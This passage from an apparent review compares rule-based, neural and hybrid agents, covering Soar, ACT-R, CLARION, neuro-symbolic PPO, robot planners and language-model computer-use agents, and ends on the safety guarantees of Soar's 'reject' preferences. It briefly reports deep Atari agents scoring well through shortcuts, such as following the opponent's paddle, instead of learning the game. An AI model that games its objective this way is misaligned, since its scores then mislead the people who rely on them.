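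Psychologists also judge a model by whether it makes the same mistakes as people. Anderson and Lebiere list a model that drives a simulated car among ACT-R's achievements, and it predicts how much worse people drive when they use a phone. That prediction is valuable to someone who designs dashboards, but a company building a self-driving car would want its software to avoid this human weakness.

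## Experiments in small simulated worlds

In a simulated world, researchers can repeat a comparison of agents with and without rules hundreds of times. In most such experiments, a few good rules speed up learning, often by a large margin. Whether the rules also improve the final result depends on the task and on how the agent uses them.

### One rule in a river-crossing puzzle

Nason and Laird first tested reinforcement learning in Soar on the puzzle Missionaries and Cannibals. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The agent received a reward of 1 for getting everyone across, −1 for a move that left the missionaries outnumbered, and 0 for any other move. It learned one number for each combination of situation and move.

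Over 500 runs, the agent went from nearly random play to regular success. Nason and Laird then repeated the 500 runs with one extra symbolic preference, which marked any move that undid the previous one as the worst available. The agent learned much faster and wandered far less. Their plots of moves per run use a scale of 250 for the agent without the rule and 45 for the agent with it. They give no averages, so the plots show only the approximate size of the gain.

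The choice between a "worst" and a "reject" preference in the rule matters. If the agent begins by sending one cannibal across alone, the only possible next move is to bring the same cannibal back. A "worst" preference allows this because there is no alternative, whereas "reject" would leave the agent stuck.

The rule also gave the agent information that the plain learner lacked. The learned numbers depended only on where the people and the boat were, so they could not reflect the agent's previous move. The improved agent had both a useful rule and the memory that the rule needed, and Nason and Laird did not test an agent with only the memory.

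The other experiment compared learned values with hand-written rules. In Eaters, an agent like Pac-Man moves around a board and earns 10 points for bonus food and 5 for normal food. One agent learned a value for each kind of neighbouring cell. After 20 training runs of 600 moves, the values were 50.12 for bonus food, 29.38 for normal food and 5.66 for an empty cell. They are higher than the immediate rewards because they include the expected points from food eaten later. An agent with hand-written rules that preferred bonus food to normal food, and normal food to an empty cell, performed identically.

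Another agent also learned 56 numbers about the cells it could reach on its second move. These helped mainly when the neighbouring cells were all the same. With four empty neighbours, for example, it could choose to go east towards food two cells away rather than west towards a wall. The gain was consistent but small. In this world, 12,000 moves of practice mostly reproduced an ordering that a programmer could have written in two lines. Learning would have been more useful if the programmer had not known which food was better.

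### Rules that the agent finds for itself

CLARION can extract rules from its own successes, so its makers didn't have to supply any rules to test whether a rule level helped. Sun, Peterson and Merrill (1996), in *Bottom-up Skill Learning in Reactive Sequential Decision Tasks*, compared the full architecture with a Q-learning neural network alone. In their first task, an agent had to get through a small maze. It could sense only whether it had a wall, an opening or the goal to its left, in front of it and to its right.

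During 60 training episodes, the agent with only a network made 15,348 moves on average. Eight versions of CLARION, which differed in how they combined the levels and in whether they revised their rules, made about 4,600 to 6,500 moves. They ended up with only six to nine rules on average. The researchers then put the trained agents in the same maze and in a larger one. The table shows the average number of moves to the goal for the version that followed its rules on 80% of the steps where a rule applied.

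| Agent | Training maze | Larger maze |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning alone | 149 | 1,681 |
| CLARION, both levels | 11 | 492 |
| CLARION, network only | 36 | 1,290 |
| CLARION, rules only | 13 | 234 |

In all eight versions of CLARION, the rules and the network together did better in the training maze than either alone. In the larger maze, the four versions that left the rules unchanged after extracting them did better with the rules alone than with the full system, whose network had learned habits suited to the old layout. In the other four, which widened and narrowed the rules after extraction, the rules alone did worse than the full system. Revising the rules also did not speed up learning in the training maze.

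The advantage was even larger in a simulated minefield, where the agent steered a submarine using sonar, a fuel gauge, and the direction and distance of the target. Each of the 500 training episodes had a new layout of ten mines. The network-only agent reached the target in 38 episodes, while the versions of CLARION reached it in 254 to 302.

These are large effects, and the comparison was fair to the simpler agent because Sun and colleagues first tuned the network's settings by trial and error. But the network was a poor choice for the maze. The agent has three sensors with three possible readings each, so it can receive at most 27 inputs, and a table of 81 values would have covered every combination of input and action. Like CLARION's rule level, a table can learn from a single success without disturbing its other entries. The effects in the maze may therefore come more from having a fast,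 separate memory than from having rules. A table would be far less practical in the minefield, with its many gauge readings.

Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1998), in *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning*, varied how readily CLARION formed rules in a harder minefield with 60 mines, to imitate people who performed the task under different conditions. Some people also had to listen for words from a particular category, which presumably left them less attention for explicit reasoning, and they did worse. CLARION also did worse when the researchers raised its threshold for extracting a rule. Other people described their thinking during replays of some episodes, and they improved, as did the matching version of CLARION, which had a lower threshold and replayed stored episodes.

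But adding rules sometimes hurt performance. People who had to describe their thinking on 15 of 25 episodes succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 33% for those who did so less often. To reproduce this, the researchers lowered CLARION's threshold for forming rules even further. The experiment is weak evidence about how people think, because the researchers chose each setting to match a human result. It is better evidence that CLARION itself did worse with too few rules or too many.

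### Learning when to use each rule

An ACT-R model can decide whether a string of letters is a word with four rules. One looks up the string in memory, one presses J if the lookup succeeds, one presses F if it fails, and one ends the task when the screen shows "FINISHED". Programmers normally keep the rules in order by making each one depend on the current stage of the task. Brasoveanu and Dotlačil (2020), in *Production-based Cognitive Models as a Test Suite for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, removed those conditions to see whether an agent could learn the order from reward.

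At each step, the agent could fire a rule or wait. It earned 1 point for finishing, and lost 0.15 points for each rule it fired and 1 point for each second. The researchers tried two forms of Q-learning. One stored a value for each combination of situation and action in a table, and the other, a deep Q-network, estimated these values with a neural network.

The table-based agent took about 5,000 episodes to learn the task with one string, 9,000 with two and 22,000 with four. Even after learning the task, it sometimes gave the highest value to a questionable action. This happened in none of the 8 situations for which it had learned anything with one string, 1 of the 13 with two and 6 of the 24 with four.

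The deep network needed about 7,500 episodes for one string and never learned the two-string task stably. It seemed to master four strings after only 2,000 episodes, much sooner than the table. But the researchers found that the network favoured the lookup rule in 82 of 108 situations, far more than made sense. An agent like this can score well in familiar situations, but its score does not show what it would do in unfamiliar ones.

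Learning to order just four rules took thousands of episodes, partly because the learning rate was only 0.001. At that rate, a value in the table needs about 700 updates to move halfway to a fixed target. ACT-R's default learning rate is 200 times higher.

A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning for Production-Based Cognitive Models* (Brasoveanu and Dotlačil, 2021), added ACT-R's own utility learning and two more versions of the deep network. The Q-learning agents learned even the more complex tasks fairly well, but ACT-R's method did not. None of the Q-learning methods was best in every respect, because they traded off learning speed, ability to handle complex tasks and the number of spurious rules.

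A likely reason for ACT-R's difficulty is that it has one utility for each rule, whatever the situation. Looking up a string should rank above waiting when the string has just appeared, but below waiting while a lookup is already under way. Fixed utilities cannot produce both rankings, so the programmer has to add a condition that separates the two cases. Q-learning has a value for each rule in each situation, so it can learn the difference. ACT-R therefore relies more on hand-written conditions than its learning mechanism might suggest. With those conditions, the model does the task correctly on the first attempt.

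### Two ways to advise a neural network

More recent work adds rules to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the policy. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method. A PPO network gives each action a probability. After a batch of experience, training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. PPO limits the change, typically by removing any incentive to raise a probability above 1.2 times its old value or lower it below 0.8 times.

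One of their two methods, H-PPO-Product, uses rules when the agent selects an action. If π(a) is the network's probability for action a, the agent selects it with probability

π̃(a) = π(a)m(a) / Σ_b π(b)m(b)

where m(a) is 1 + λε if the rules recommend the action and 1 if they do not. The number λ, at most 1, is the designers' confidence in the rules, and ε shrinks to zero during training. Suppose the network gives four actions 25% each and the rules recommend one of them. With λ and ε both at 1, the agent selects that action 40% of the time. By the end of training, the rules have no direct influence on its choices.

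The other method, H-PPO-SymLoss, changes how the network learns and leaves action selection unchanged. It turns the rules into a reference policy and adds a second training term that compares the network with it. If the rules recommend one of four actions and the designers set their confidence at 0.8, the four weights are 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which give reference probabilities of 57% for the recommended action and 14% for each of the others. When the recommended action turns out well, the extra term pushes its probability up to 1.2 times the reference, or about 69%. For any other action that turns out well, the extra term stops pushing at about 17%. Ordinary PPO training continues, so experience can still raise that action's probability further.

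The two methods should help at different stages. Changing how the agent selects actions leads it to try promising ones before it has earned any reward. The extra training term acts only on actions the agent has already tried, so it does more once the agent has had some success.

This is roughly what happened in OfficeWorld, a grid in which an agent fetches coffee and mail or visits rooms in order while avoiding plants. On the two harder tasks, H-PPO-Product learned fastest at first but levelled off below H-PPO-SymLoss, which started slowly and ended highest on both. H-PPO-Product's average score for delivering coffee and mail levelled off just above 0.65. The agent scores only when it finishes the task, and the score falls from 1 towards 0.1 as it uses up the allowed steps. If it finished every time, an average of 0.65 would mean it used about 39% of the allowed steps.

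Imperfect rules may explain part of the lower plateau. The coffee-and-mail agent used rules from a simpler task with no mail. Under one of them, the agent should go to the office as soon as it has coffee, which is a mistake if it has not yet collected the mail. But H-PPO-Product also levelled off early on the task of visiting three rooms, where the rules covered all three rooms.

The methods ranked differently in other worlds. In DoorKey, an agent has to find the key that matches a locked door, open the door and reach a goal. On the largest grid with four keys, only H-PPO-Product came close to the best possible score. It also did best in the harder versions of WaterWorld, where the agent has to touch moving balls in a given order of colours. H-PPO-SymLoss did worse than plain PPO on the middle version, which suggests that pushing an agent towards the rules early can hinder exploration.

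The most informative comparison is with the reward machine, a third way of using the same rules. It divides a task into stages and gives the agent a bonus for progressing and a penalty for falling back. On the small DoorKey grid with four keys, this agent scored zero throughout training and did worse than plain PPO, which had no rules. Correct rules can therefore make an agent perform worse if they are given to it in the wrong form.

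### Atari games

Atari games are harder for rule-based agents because much of the skill is reacting quickly to moving objects. In 2023, Quentin Delfosse, Hikaru Shindo and colleagues introduced NUDGE, which uses a trained neural network to guide a search for useful logical rules. It then learns a weight for each rule, and the agent plays by the weighted rules. People can read such a policy, but it can use only the objects and relations its designers named.

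BlendRL, from the same research group, combines a neural policy with the logical one and learns how much weight to give each from moment to moment. In Seaquest, a submarine has to shoot enemies and surface before its oxygen runs out. It is easy to write a rule for when to surface, while a network is better suited to aiming and dodging. Shindo and colleagues reported that the blended agents outperformed both purely neural and purely logical ones in the Atari games they tested.

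In this comparison, the logical part works from a description of the objects in the scene, while the network works from the image. The hybrid agent therefore has an extra source of information as well as extra structure. A network given the same description would be a stronger baseline.

In 2025, Delfosse and colleagues tested trained deep agents on simplified versions of the Atari games they had learned. People coped well with the changes, but scores fell sharply for the agents because the agents relied on shortcuts, such as following the opponent's paddle in Pong. This is strong evidence that an agent can score high in one version of a game without learning the game as people understand it. It supports hybrids only indirectly, because a symbolic rule would still work after a change in the opponent if it tracked the ball, but would fail as the network did if it tracked the opponent's paddle.

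### What happens as learned rules accumulate

An agent that keeps forming rules also has to keep checking them against its situation. If each variable in a rule could stand for any of ten objects, a rule with three variables has up to 1,000 combinations to check, and a rule with six has up to a million. In 1990, Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom found that some of Soar's learned rules took so much computation to match that learning slowed the agent down. A better matching algorithm later reduced the problem considerably but did not eliminate it.

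*Long-Term Symbolic Learning* (Kennedy and Trafton, 2007) reviews this work and describes two remedies that involve forgetting. William Kennedy and Kenneth De Jong improved Soar's speed by deleting rules it had not used for a long time. In an earlier experiment with a different program, Shaul Markovitch and Paul Scott removed learned rules at random after 5,000 training problems. Performance peaked when they had removed about 90% of the rules.

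Kennedy and Trafton then ran Soar and ACT-R on long series of simple problems that each required moving one of three blocks. Soar learned eight rules, all by the 15th problem. ACT-R learned between 34 and 37 rules and needed up to 1,751 problems to do so. Soar's rules applied to any blocks in a given arrangement, but ACT-R's applied only to particular blocks, so it had to learn each case separately.

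ACT-R also slowed down and eventually froze, after as few as 340 problems on an old computer. Kennedy and Trafton found the same problem in a model that only counted to ten and learned no rules, so the slowdown did not depend on a growing number of rules. One cause was a programming fault that never removed temporary names from memory. The other was ACT-R's formula for the activation of facts, which in its full form requires a record of every past use of each fact. When the researchers cleared the names and kept exact records of only the most recent uses, the program ran well past the point where it had failed.

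Both architectures slowed down with long use, but only Soar's slowdown is clearly linked to learned rules. Kennedy and Trafton expected large numbers of rules to cause trouble in ACT-R too, but did not observe this in their experiments. A neural network of fixed size does not slow down as it learns, because each decision takes the same amount of computation, but it is prone to forgetting over long periods.

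### The problem of supplied knowledge

The main weakness of many of these comparisons is that a hybrid with the right rules already has part of the solution. The three DoorKey rules are to pick up the key that matches the door, use it on the door and then go to the goal, which is the whole solution apart from navigation. An agent given these rules is very likely to learn faster than one that has to discover how to use keys.

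Rules also bring in knowledge through the terms they use. For example, someone has to write the program that determines whether a key and a door are the same colour. In WaterWorld, the rules can test whether the agent has already touched red, while the observation that Murari and colleagues describe includes only the colours the agent is touching now. The hybrid therefore has a memory that the plain learner may lack, as with the last move in Missionaries and Cannibals.

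Learning the rules from experience does not entirely remove the problem. Murari and colleagues say their rules come from experience in small versions of each task, and they took the ones they list for DoorKey and OfficeWorld from earlier papers. The learning curves for the harder tasks leave out whatever experience produced those rules. CLARION comes closer to a fair test because it extracts its rules during the episodes counted in the comparison.

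A fair comparison would give the hybrid and the plain learner the same information and the same earlier experience. If a rule can test for the last move or the colour of a key, the plain learner should receive those facts as inputs. In DoorKey, Murari and colleagues trained agents for 5 million steps on the smallest grid and 100 million on the largest. If the hybrid's rules come from the small grid, the plain learner should be able to start on the large one with a network already trained on the small one.

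The plain learner could also receive the content of the rules in a form it can use, such as examples of an agent following them. If it then caught up, the benefit would have come from the knowledge itself, not from keeping it as explicit rules. The comparison with the reward machine partly tests this, because it holds the rules constant and changes only how the agent uses them.

The people who write the rules should not see the test tasks beforehand, and the experimenters should include some wrong rules. Murari and colleagues used incomplete rules, which is more realistic than a perfect set, but they did not measure how performance falls as the share of wrong rules rises. Training should also continue until both agents stop improving, because H-PPO-Product would have looked like the better method in OfficeWorld if the experiment had ended early.

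A comparison of agents with and without hand-written rules should count the work of writing the rules as well as the practice they save. Suppose a rule takes an hour to write and saves 10 million steps of practice. An agent in a simulator that runs 10,000 steps a second could do that practice in about 17 minutes, but a robot that takes one step a second would need about 116 days.

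## Experiments with robots and language-model agents

Robots learn slowly through practice, so developers often train them on recorded demonstrations instead. A vision-language-action model is a neural network trained this way to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared one such model, π0, with a hybrid that plans symbolically.

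### The Tower of Hanoi

In this puzzle, the player moves a tower from one place to another, one piece at a time, and may never put a larger piece on a smaller one. Duggan and colleagues used a simulated arm, with blocks instead of discs and platforms instead of rods. The shortest solution for a tower of n blocks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three blocks and 15 for four.

In the hybrid, a detector estimates each block's position from the camera images, a planner finds the sequence of moves, and small neural networks carry out each pick and place. The hybrid's rules came from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves, none of which showed the whole puzzle being solved. People labelled the steps from one arrangement to the next, and a solver inferred the conditions and effects of each kind of move. π0 trained on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games.

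One version of π0 received only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi". Another received the optimal plan, one step at a time.

| Task | Hybrid | π0, single instruction | π0, optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (not in training) | 78% | 0% | 0% |

Training the hybrid took 34 minutes and 0.85 megajoules, about 1.2% of the 68.5 megajoules that the single-instruction version of π0 needed. These figures exclude π0's original training, which also prepared it for many other tasks.

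The puzzle suits a planner unusually well. Its rules are few, complete and fixed, the cameras can see the blocks, and each move has one definite result. Three blocks have only 27 legal arrangements and four have 81, so a planner can search them all almost instantly. The same rules cover any number of blocks, but the sequence of moves changes. With three blocks, the first move is to the right-hand platform, and with four it is to the middle. An agent that has learned the three-block sequence instead of the rules therefore gets the first move wrong with four blocks. Most household jobs, such as folding a shirt, have states and moves that no one could list so completely.

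Planning may explain little of the difference on three blocks. If each move succeeds independently at the rate for single moves, the hybrid should complete seven in a row 93% of the time and π0 38% of the time. The actual figures were close, at 95% and 34%, so the hybrid may have done better mainly because it gripped and placed blocks more accurately. Duggan and colleagues also found that π0 failed mostly because of execution errors, such as repeatedly missing a grasp.

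The four-block result is better evidence for explicit rules. At an 87% success rate per move, π0 would complete 15 correct moves about 12% of the time, but it never finished because it started on the three-block sequence instead. The version given the optimal plan did the same, even though its instructions named the middle platform, so the controller could not reliably follow a correct plan.

In *NS-VLA*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison by adding a symbolic plan to a vision-language-action model and testing the result against the original. Their system splits the instruction into simple steps and tracks the current one. The success rate rose from 71.2% to 76.5% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, and from 40% to 60% on a real robot. These gains are much smaller than the 61-point gain on the three-block tower, and they may come partly from extra practice the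 system received.

### Household tasks

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* reports tests on 200 tasks in VirtualHome and 134 in ALFWorld, both simulated environments. A typical task is to find an object, heat it and put it somewhere. The agent issues commands such as "open the fridge", and the simulator carries out the movements.

The developers gave the hybrid a file listing the conditions and effects of every action. A simple program translated each goal from the benchmark's symbolic notes. The agent had to use a model that reads images and text to find out what was in the room and where.

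The same model then writes the plan, while a program blocks any word that cannot lead to a possible action. Suppose the fridge is closed and the model gives a 60% chance to "put the apple in the fridge", 30% to "open the fridge" and 10% to "pick up the knife". The program removes the first option, and the others rise to 75% and 25%. A tree search tries different continuations and favours those that end closer to the goal.

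The table compares this hybrid with models that chose each action directly from their observations. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

| Agent | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, 4 billion | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| Hybrid, 27 billion | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Direct, 4 billion | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Direct, 27 billion | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Direct, Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0% | 50.8% |

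The 27-billion-parameter model needed both blocking and search to succeed on most ALFWorld tasks. Planning from the same description of the room, it succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with neither, 32.3% with blocking alone, 29.2% with search alone and 95.5% with both. Blocking ensures that each action is possible but not that it is useful, and search without blocking wastes time on impossible actions. In VirtualHome, where successful plans had at most eight actions, either one was enough to reach about 99%.

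The smallest direct model had trouble recovering from errors. After its first failed action, it immediately repeated the same request in nearly three-quarters of cases. The hybrid failed mainly when it overlooked something, such as a fork that blended into a tabletop. Rules about forks could not help then because the fork was missing from the hybrid's description of the room.

The hybrid's file contained knowledge that the direct models had to work out from instructions and error messages, which is the usual confound in such comparisons. The result shows how much a correct description of the actions can help a small model, but not how hard it would be to write one for a real home.

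### Succeeding every time

Many computer tasks recur, such as filing the same kind of expense report every month. Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, had an agent work through such a task once and then turned its actions into a reusable program. They did the work at Simular, a company that makes computer-use agents.

A language model writes the agent's program, so no person has to supply the rules. The program fixes the order of the steps and calls a neural network only to handle things that vary, such as the position of a button on the screen. Other models check test runs, and a coding model revises the program when a run fails. In one task, the agent had to make the background of every slide blue. The first program tried to select all the slides with a keyboard shortcut that had no effect, so only the first slide changed. The revised program edited every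 slide directly in the file.

Suh and colleagues measured reliability by pass^3, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all three attempts. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks three times and succeed in 15 of their 30 attempts. The first completes five tasks every time and the other five never, so its pass^3 is 50%. The second completes five tasks once and the other five twice, so its pass^3 is zero. Both have a pass^1, or average success rate, of 50%. The second agent would score 100% on pass@3, another common measure, which counts a task if at least one attempt succeeds.

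With more than three attempts per task, pass^3 is the share of possible groups of three attempts that contain no failure. Five attempts form ten such groups. If the agent succeeds in four of the five, four groups contain no failure, so the task counts as 0.4. In general, for c successes in n attempts, pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n.

Suh and colleagues used 361 tasks from OSWorld, which covers everyday desktop software, and 169 from ScienceBoard, which covers scientific programs. The baseline was the same language model working out every step from scratch.

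| Test and model | Agent, pass^1 | Agent, pass^3 | Program, pass^1 | Program, pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceBoard, GPT-5.6 Terra | 27.0% | 13.6% | 29.2% | 26.0% |
| ScienceBoard, Claude Opus 5 | 38.7% | 29.6% | 48.7% | 42.6% |
| OSWorld, GPT-5.6 Terra | 55.9% | 34.6% | 53.6% | 50.4% |
| OSWorld, Claude Opus 5 | 74.1% | 68.4% | 72.9% | 72.0% |

The programs gained between 3.6 and 15.8 points on pass^3. On OSWorld they succeeded slightly less often in a single attempt, so their pass^3 gain there came entirely from greater consistency across attempts.

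Turning the steps into code was not enough. When Suh and colleagues skipped the testing and revision, the programs gave consistent results on OSWorld with Claude Opus 5, but many were wrong every time, with a pass^1 of 46.7% and a pass^3 of 45.2%.

Using programs reduced costs more than it improved reliability. On ScienceBoard with GPT-5.6 Terra, a program cost $2.03 to create and about half a cent to run, while the agent cost 8.1 cents a run, so the program paid for itself after 27 runs. Across the four settings, programs were 15 to 217 times cheaper per run and recovered their creation cost after 3 to 27 runs.

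A saved program is less useful when the task changes. Suh and colleagues developed programs on variants of a task and tried them on the original, which differed in details such as the date or file name. Only 55% of these programs succeeded in all three attempts. The programs also did worse than the agent on OSWorld-V2, where tasks take skilled people more than an hour on average. Their pass^3 was 16.8%, against 22.4% for the agent. The programs averaged 970 lines and often went wrong when recalculating values that the agent had read from the screen.

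### Goal graphs in Minecraft

Long tasks can also fail because an agent loses track of what has to come first. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) proposes giving language models an explicit graph of goals and their requirements, and describes tests in the game Minecraft. For example, to make a diamond axe, a player needs diamonds and sticks. Mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, which requires iron ingots, which require ore, a furnace and fuel. The agent retrieves the relevant part of the graph and plans from it. If a step fails, the agent can look up what is missing.

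A language model built the graph from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files. The tests covered 66 tasks, with 30 runs of each. With the graph, Llama 3.2-Vision completed 66.1% of its attempts to make diamond items, while every baseline using the same model completed none. Gemma 3 completed 31.7% with the graph, and its best baseline completed 11.5%.

One baseline, GraphRAG, used a graph of facts drawn from the same sources as the goal graph. On stone items with Llama, it succeeded 37.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the goal graph. This is fairly good evidence that the form of the knowledge mattered. But Minecraft's recipe files already list what each item requires, so the language model had much less to work out than it would from a hospital's guidelines, for example. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested these graphs outside Minecraft.

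### Language models that write rules

In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had language models write Soar rules for water-jug puzzles from a plain-language description. In one puzzle, the agent has a 3-litre jug and a 5-litre jug and must measure one litre. It can fill the small jug, empty it into the large one, fill it again and top up the large one, which leaves one litre in the small jug.

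Yuan and colleagues used 100 puzzles to test a system in which one language model writes rules, Soar runs them, and another model reads the record of the run and suggests improvements. The rule-writing model can also look up Soar's documentation and its own best earlier rules. Language models given no example never produced working rules. With one hand-written example, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 55 puzzles and Qwen-Max on 66. The full system succeeded on 86 with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and on 91 with Qwen-Max.

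Yuan and colleagues see the smaller model's result as a sign that good architecture can matter more than scale. But the smaller model could test and revise its rules many times, while the larger one had only one try, so the comparison mostly measures the value of feedback. When the researchers removed the model that gives feedback, success fell by 23 points.

The generated rules were also much faster. Qwen-Max's rules averaged about 16 decision cycles, against 27,019 for a hand-written set. This comparison overstates the advantage of the generated rules, because the researchers had kept the hand-written ones basic. A 7-litre and a 9-litre jug have at most 80 combinations of whole litres, so a short conventional search program would find the best solution almost immediately. The system also measured its rules on the same puzzle it had used to improve them.

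*NL2CA* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined rules from a language model with learned utilities like those in ACT-R. Thirty-four people drove through three situations in virtual reality and then explained their decisions. A language model turned the explanations into logical formulas, and those of the form "whenever a is true, b is true" became production rules. The system discarded formulas that needed "until" or "eventually", which a production rule cannot express. It then adjusted each rule's utility according to whether the rule led to the action the human driver had chosen.

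On average, the resulting agents completed 78.6% of their test drives, compared with 65.3% for a model experts built by hand. They did better on the highway and at an intersection, but slightly worse when changing lanes. When the language model also filled gaps in the interviews from its own knowledge, the average fell to 50.8%. Deng and colleagues suspect that the language model's additions made the conditions too narrow. The simulator supplied exact labels for cars and pedestrians, and the comparison included no purely learned driver, so the experiment compares ways of writing the rules without testing whether a driving agent needs them.

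Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, asked ChatGPT to translate a counting program between ACT-R and Soar, six times in each direction. The initial syntax error rates were 67% from ACT-R to Soar and 72% from Soar to ACT-R, and some translations referred to buffers that do not exist. All the translations worked after experts pointed out the mistakes, usually over two or three rounds. Translation is difficult partly because Soar handles impasses automatically, whereas an ACT-R program needs explicit rules for them. The test used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both long out of date by 2026, so newer models would probably make fewer errors. It also covered only counting, which is about the easiest task available.

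### The cost of checking

The effort needed to check a language model's rules depends on the task. The jug puzzles take almost none, because Soar can run the rules and test whether a jug holds the right amount of water. Deng and colleagues needed recordings of human drivers, and Ganeriwala and colleagues needed experts in both architectures.

Language models can do some of the checking too, though not always well. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, the models that judged the final programs accepted only 11% to 40% of the reliable ones, and also accepted 6% to 31% of the unreliable ones. Rejecting a reliable program only adds revision work, but accepting an unreliable one can put it into use.

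Leung and colleagues point out that their method is circular, because a language model that makes mistakes about the order of steps also writes the graph meant to correct them. They recommend treating the graph as a hypothesis, checking it against its sources and having experts review it where errors would be serious.

Checking is hardest for the rules that matter most, because they often fail only in rare situations. If a rule is wrong in one situation in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 random trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A person can check a rule like "never enter a stairwell" by reading it in a few seconds, but this helps less if a language model writes a thousand rules and nobody has time to read them. Language models have therefore shifted much of the work from writing rules to checking them, and they reduce the total work mainly where a program can do the checking.

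### Results with stronger models

Many of the baselines were weak by the standards of 2026. π0 dates from 2024, and the Minecraft tests used small open models. Suh and colleagues used much stronger models. On OSWorld, pass^3 improved by 15.8 points with GPT-5.6 Terra but by only 3.6 with Claude Opus 5, which was already fairly consistent. On ScienceBoard, where both models failed most tasks, the two gains were similar, at 12.4 and 13.0 points.

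The household experiments show a similar pattern. In VirtualHome, the hybrid's lead over a direct model of the same size fell from 89 points at 4 billion parameters to 36.5 at 27 billion. When the researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash three more times with extended reasoning, it averaged 87.2%, not significantly below the smallest hybrid's 94.5%. In ALFWorld, however, it averaged 55.0%, 35 points below the smallest hybrid.

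Language models have also become much better at planning. Duggan and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave optimal plans for 84% of their Tower of Hanoi problems and invalid plans for the rest, and concluded that such models were not reliable planners. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) reported more favourable results in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They created 360 new tasks based on an international planning competition and checked every solution with a program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planner 234 and GPT-3.5 none. Gemini did worse when the researchers removed all meaningful names from the tasks, but remained competitive with the best planners.

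This weakens the argument that an agent needs a separate symbolic planner, but not the argument for an explicit description of the task. Each competition task came with a complete description of the possible actions, which someone had to write. Planning is harder for models when they must discover what they need along the way. On *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests this with a very large set of software tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.06% and most other models scored below 60%.

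Newer models have also left less room for improvement on OSWorld. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent system at 90.2%, compared with 74.1% for Claude Opus 5 in Suh and colleagues' tests. The longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0 are still far from solved, and Simular's neuro-symbolic hybrid is competitive on them but has no clear lead. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* ranks systems by the share of checkpoints they reach, which was 73.0% for Simular's agent and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 77.9%, though on a modified version of the tasks. Simular's agent completed 28.25% of tasks in full, and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7%.

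In robotics, the case for explicit structure has held up better. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) still describes vision-language-action models as brittle in long procedures, and adds graphs of the steps and their order. Another approach uses symbols only to produce training data. In *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026), a symbolic planner generated random legal moves on a real four-disc Tower of Hanoi, and a robot used those moves to learn a model for planning its own solution.

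The cost advantage of saved programs has so far grown with stronger models. On OSWorld, a saved program was 67 times cheaper per run than GPT-5.6 Terra and 217 times cheaper than Claude Opus 5, because each model step that the program replaces costs more with the stronger model. Agents are also getting faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an average of about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the shorter tasks of the original OSWorld, Suh and colleagues' agents took five or six minutes, and their saved programs took one or two.

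## What can be proved about an agent constrained by rules

A proof can show that an agent will never do something harmful, provided that certain assumptions hold, whereas experiments can show only that it seldom does. Laird claims that rules make learning less risky in Soar. How far a proof can support this claim depends on exactly what a "reject" preference does.

### What "reject" guarantees in Soar

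Soar's online manual gives the order in which the architecture processes preferences. It first looks for an operator that a rule has marked "require". If there is none, it collects the proposed operators and removes those marked "prohibit" and then those marked "reject". It then compares the remaining operators, and uses learned numbers last. So if a rule rejects an operator at the moment of decision, and no rule requires it, Soar will not select it, whatever the agent has learned so far.

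"Require" is an exception, because Soar selects an operator that one rule requires and another rejects, without considering the rejection. "Prohibit" is stronger than "reject", since an operator that is both required and prohibited causes an impasse. But Penn State's *What PREFERENCES are*, a help page for Soar programmers, calls both "require" and "prohibit" unwise in many cases, so programmers may well rely on "reject".

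The guarantee is also narrow. A rejection lasts only while its rule matches, so it disappears if the stairwell sign leaves the camera's view. It also applies to an operator rather than an outcome, so a robot that cannot select "enter the stairwell" might select "follow the visitor" and end up there anyway. Each substate has its own preferences, so a rule that rejects a move in the original state doesn't automatically reject the same move as a step in a larger task. And if the rules reject every operator, Soar selects nothing, which is a problem if the robot is rolling downhill.

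A rule that rejects only the harmful step can therefore act too late. Programmers can write Soar rules that look further ahead, but they have to work out for themselves which earlier steps are dangerous.

### How a shield looks ahead

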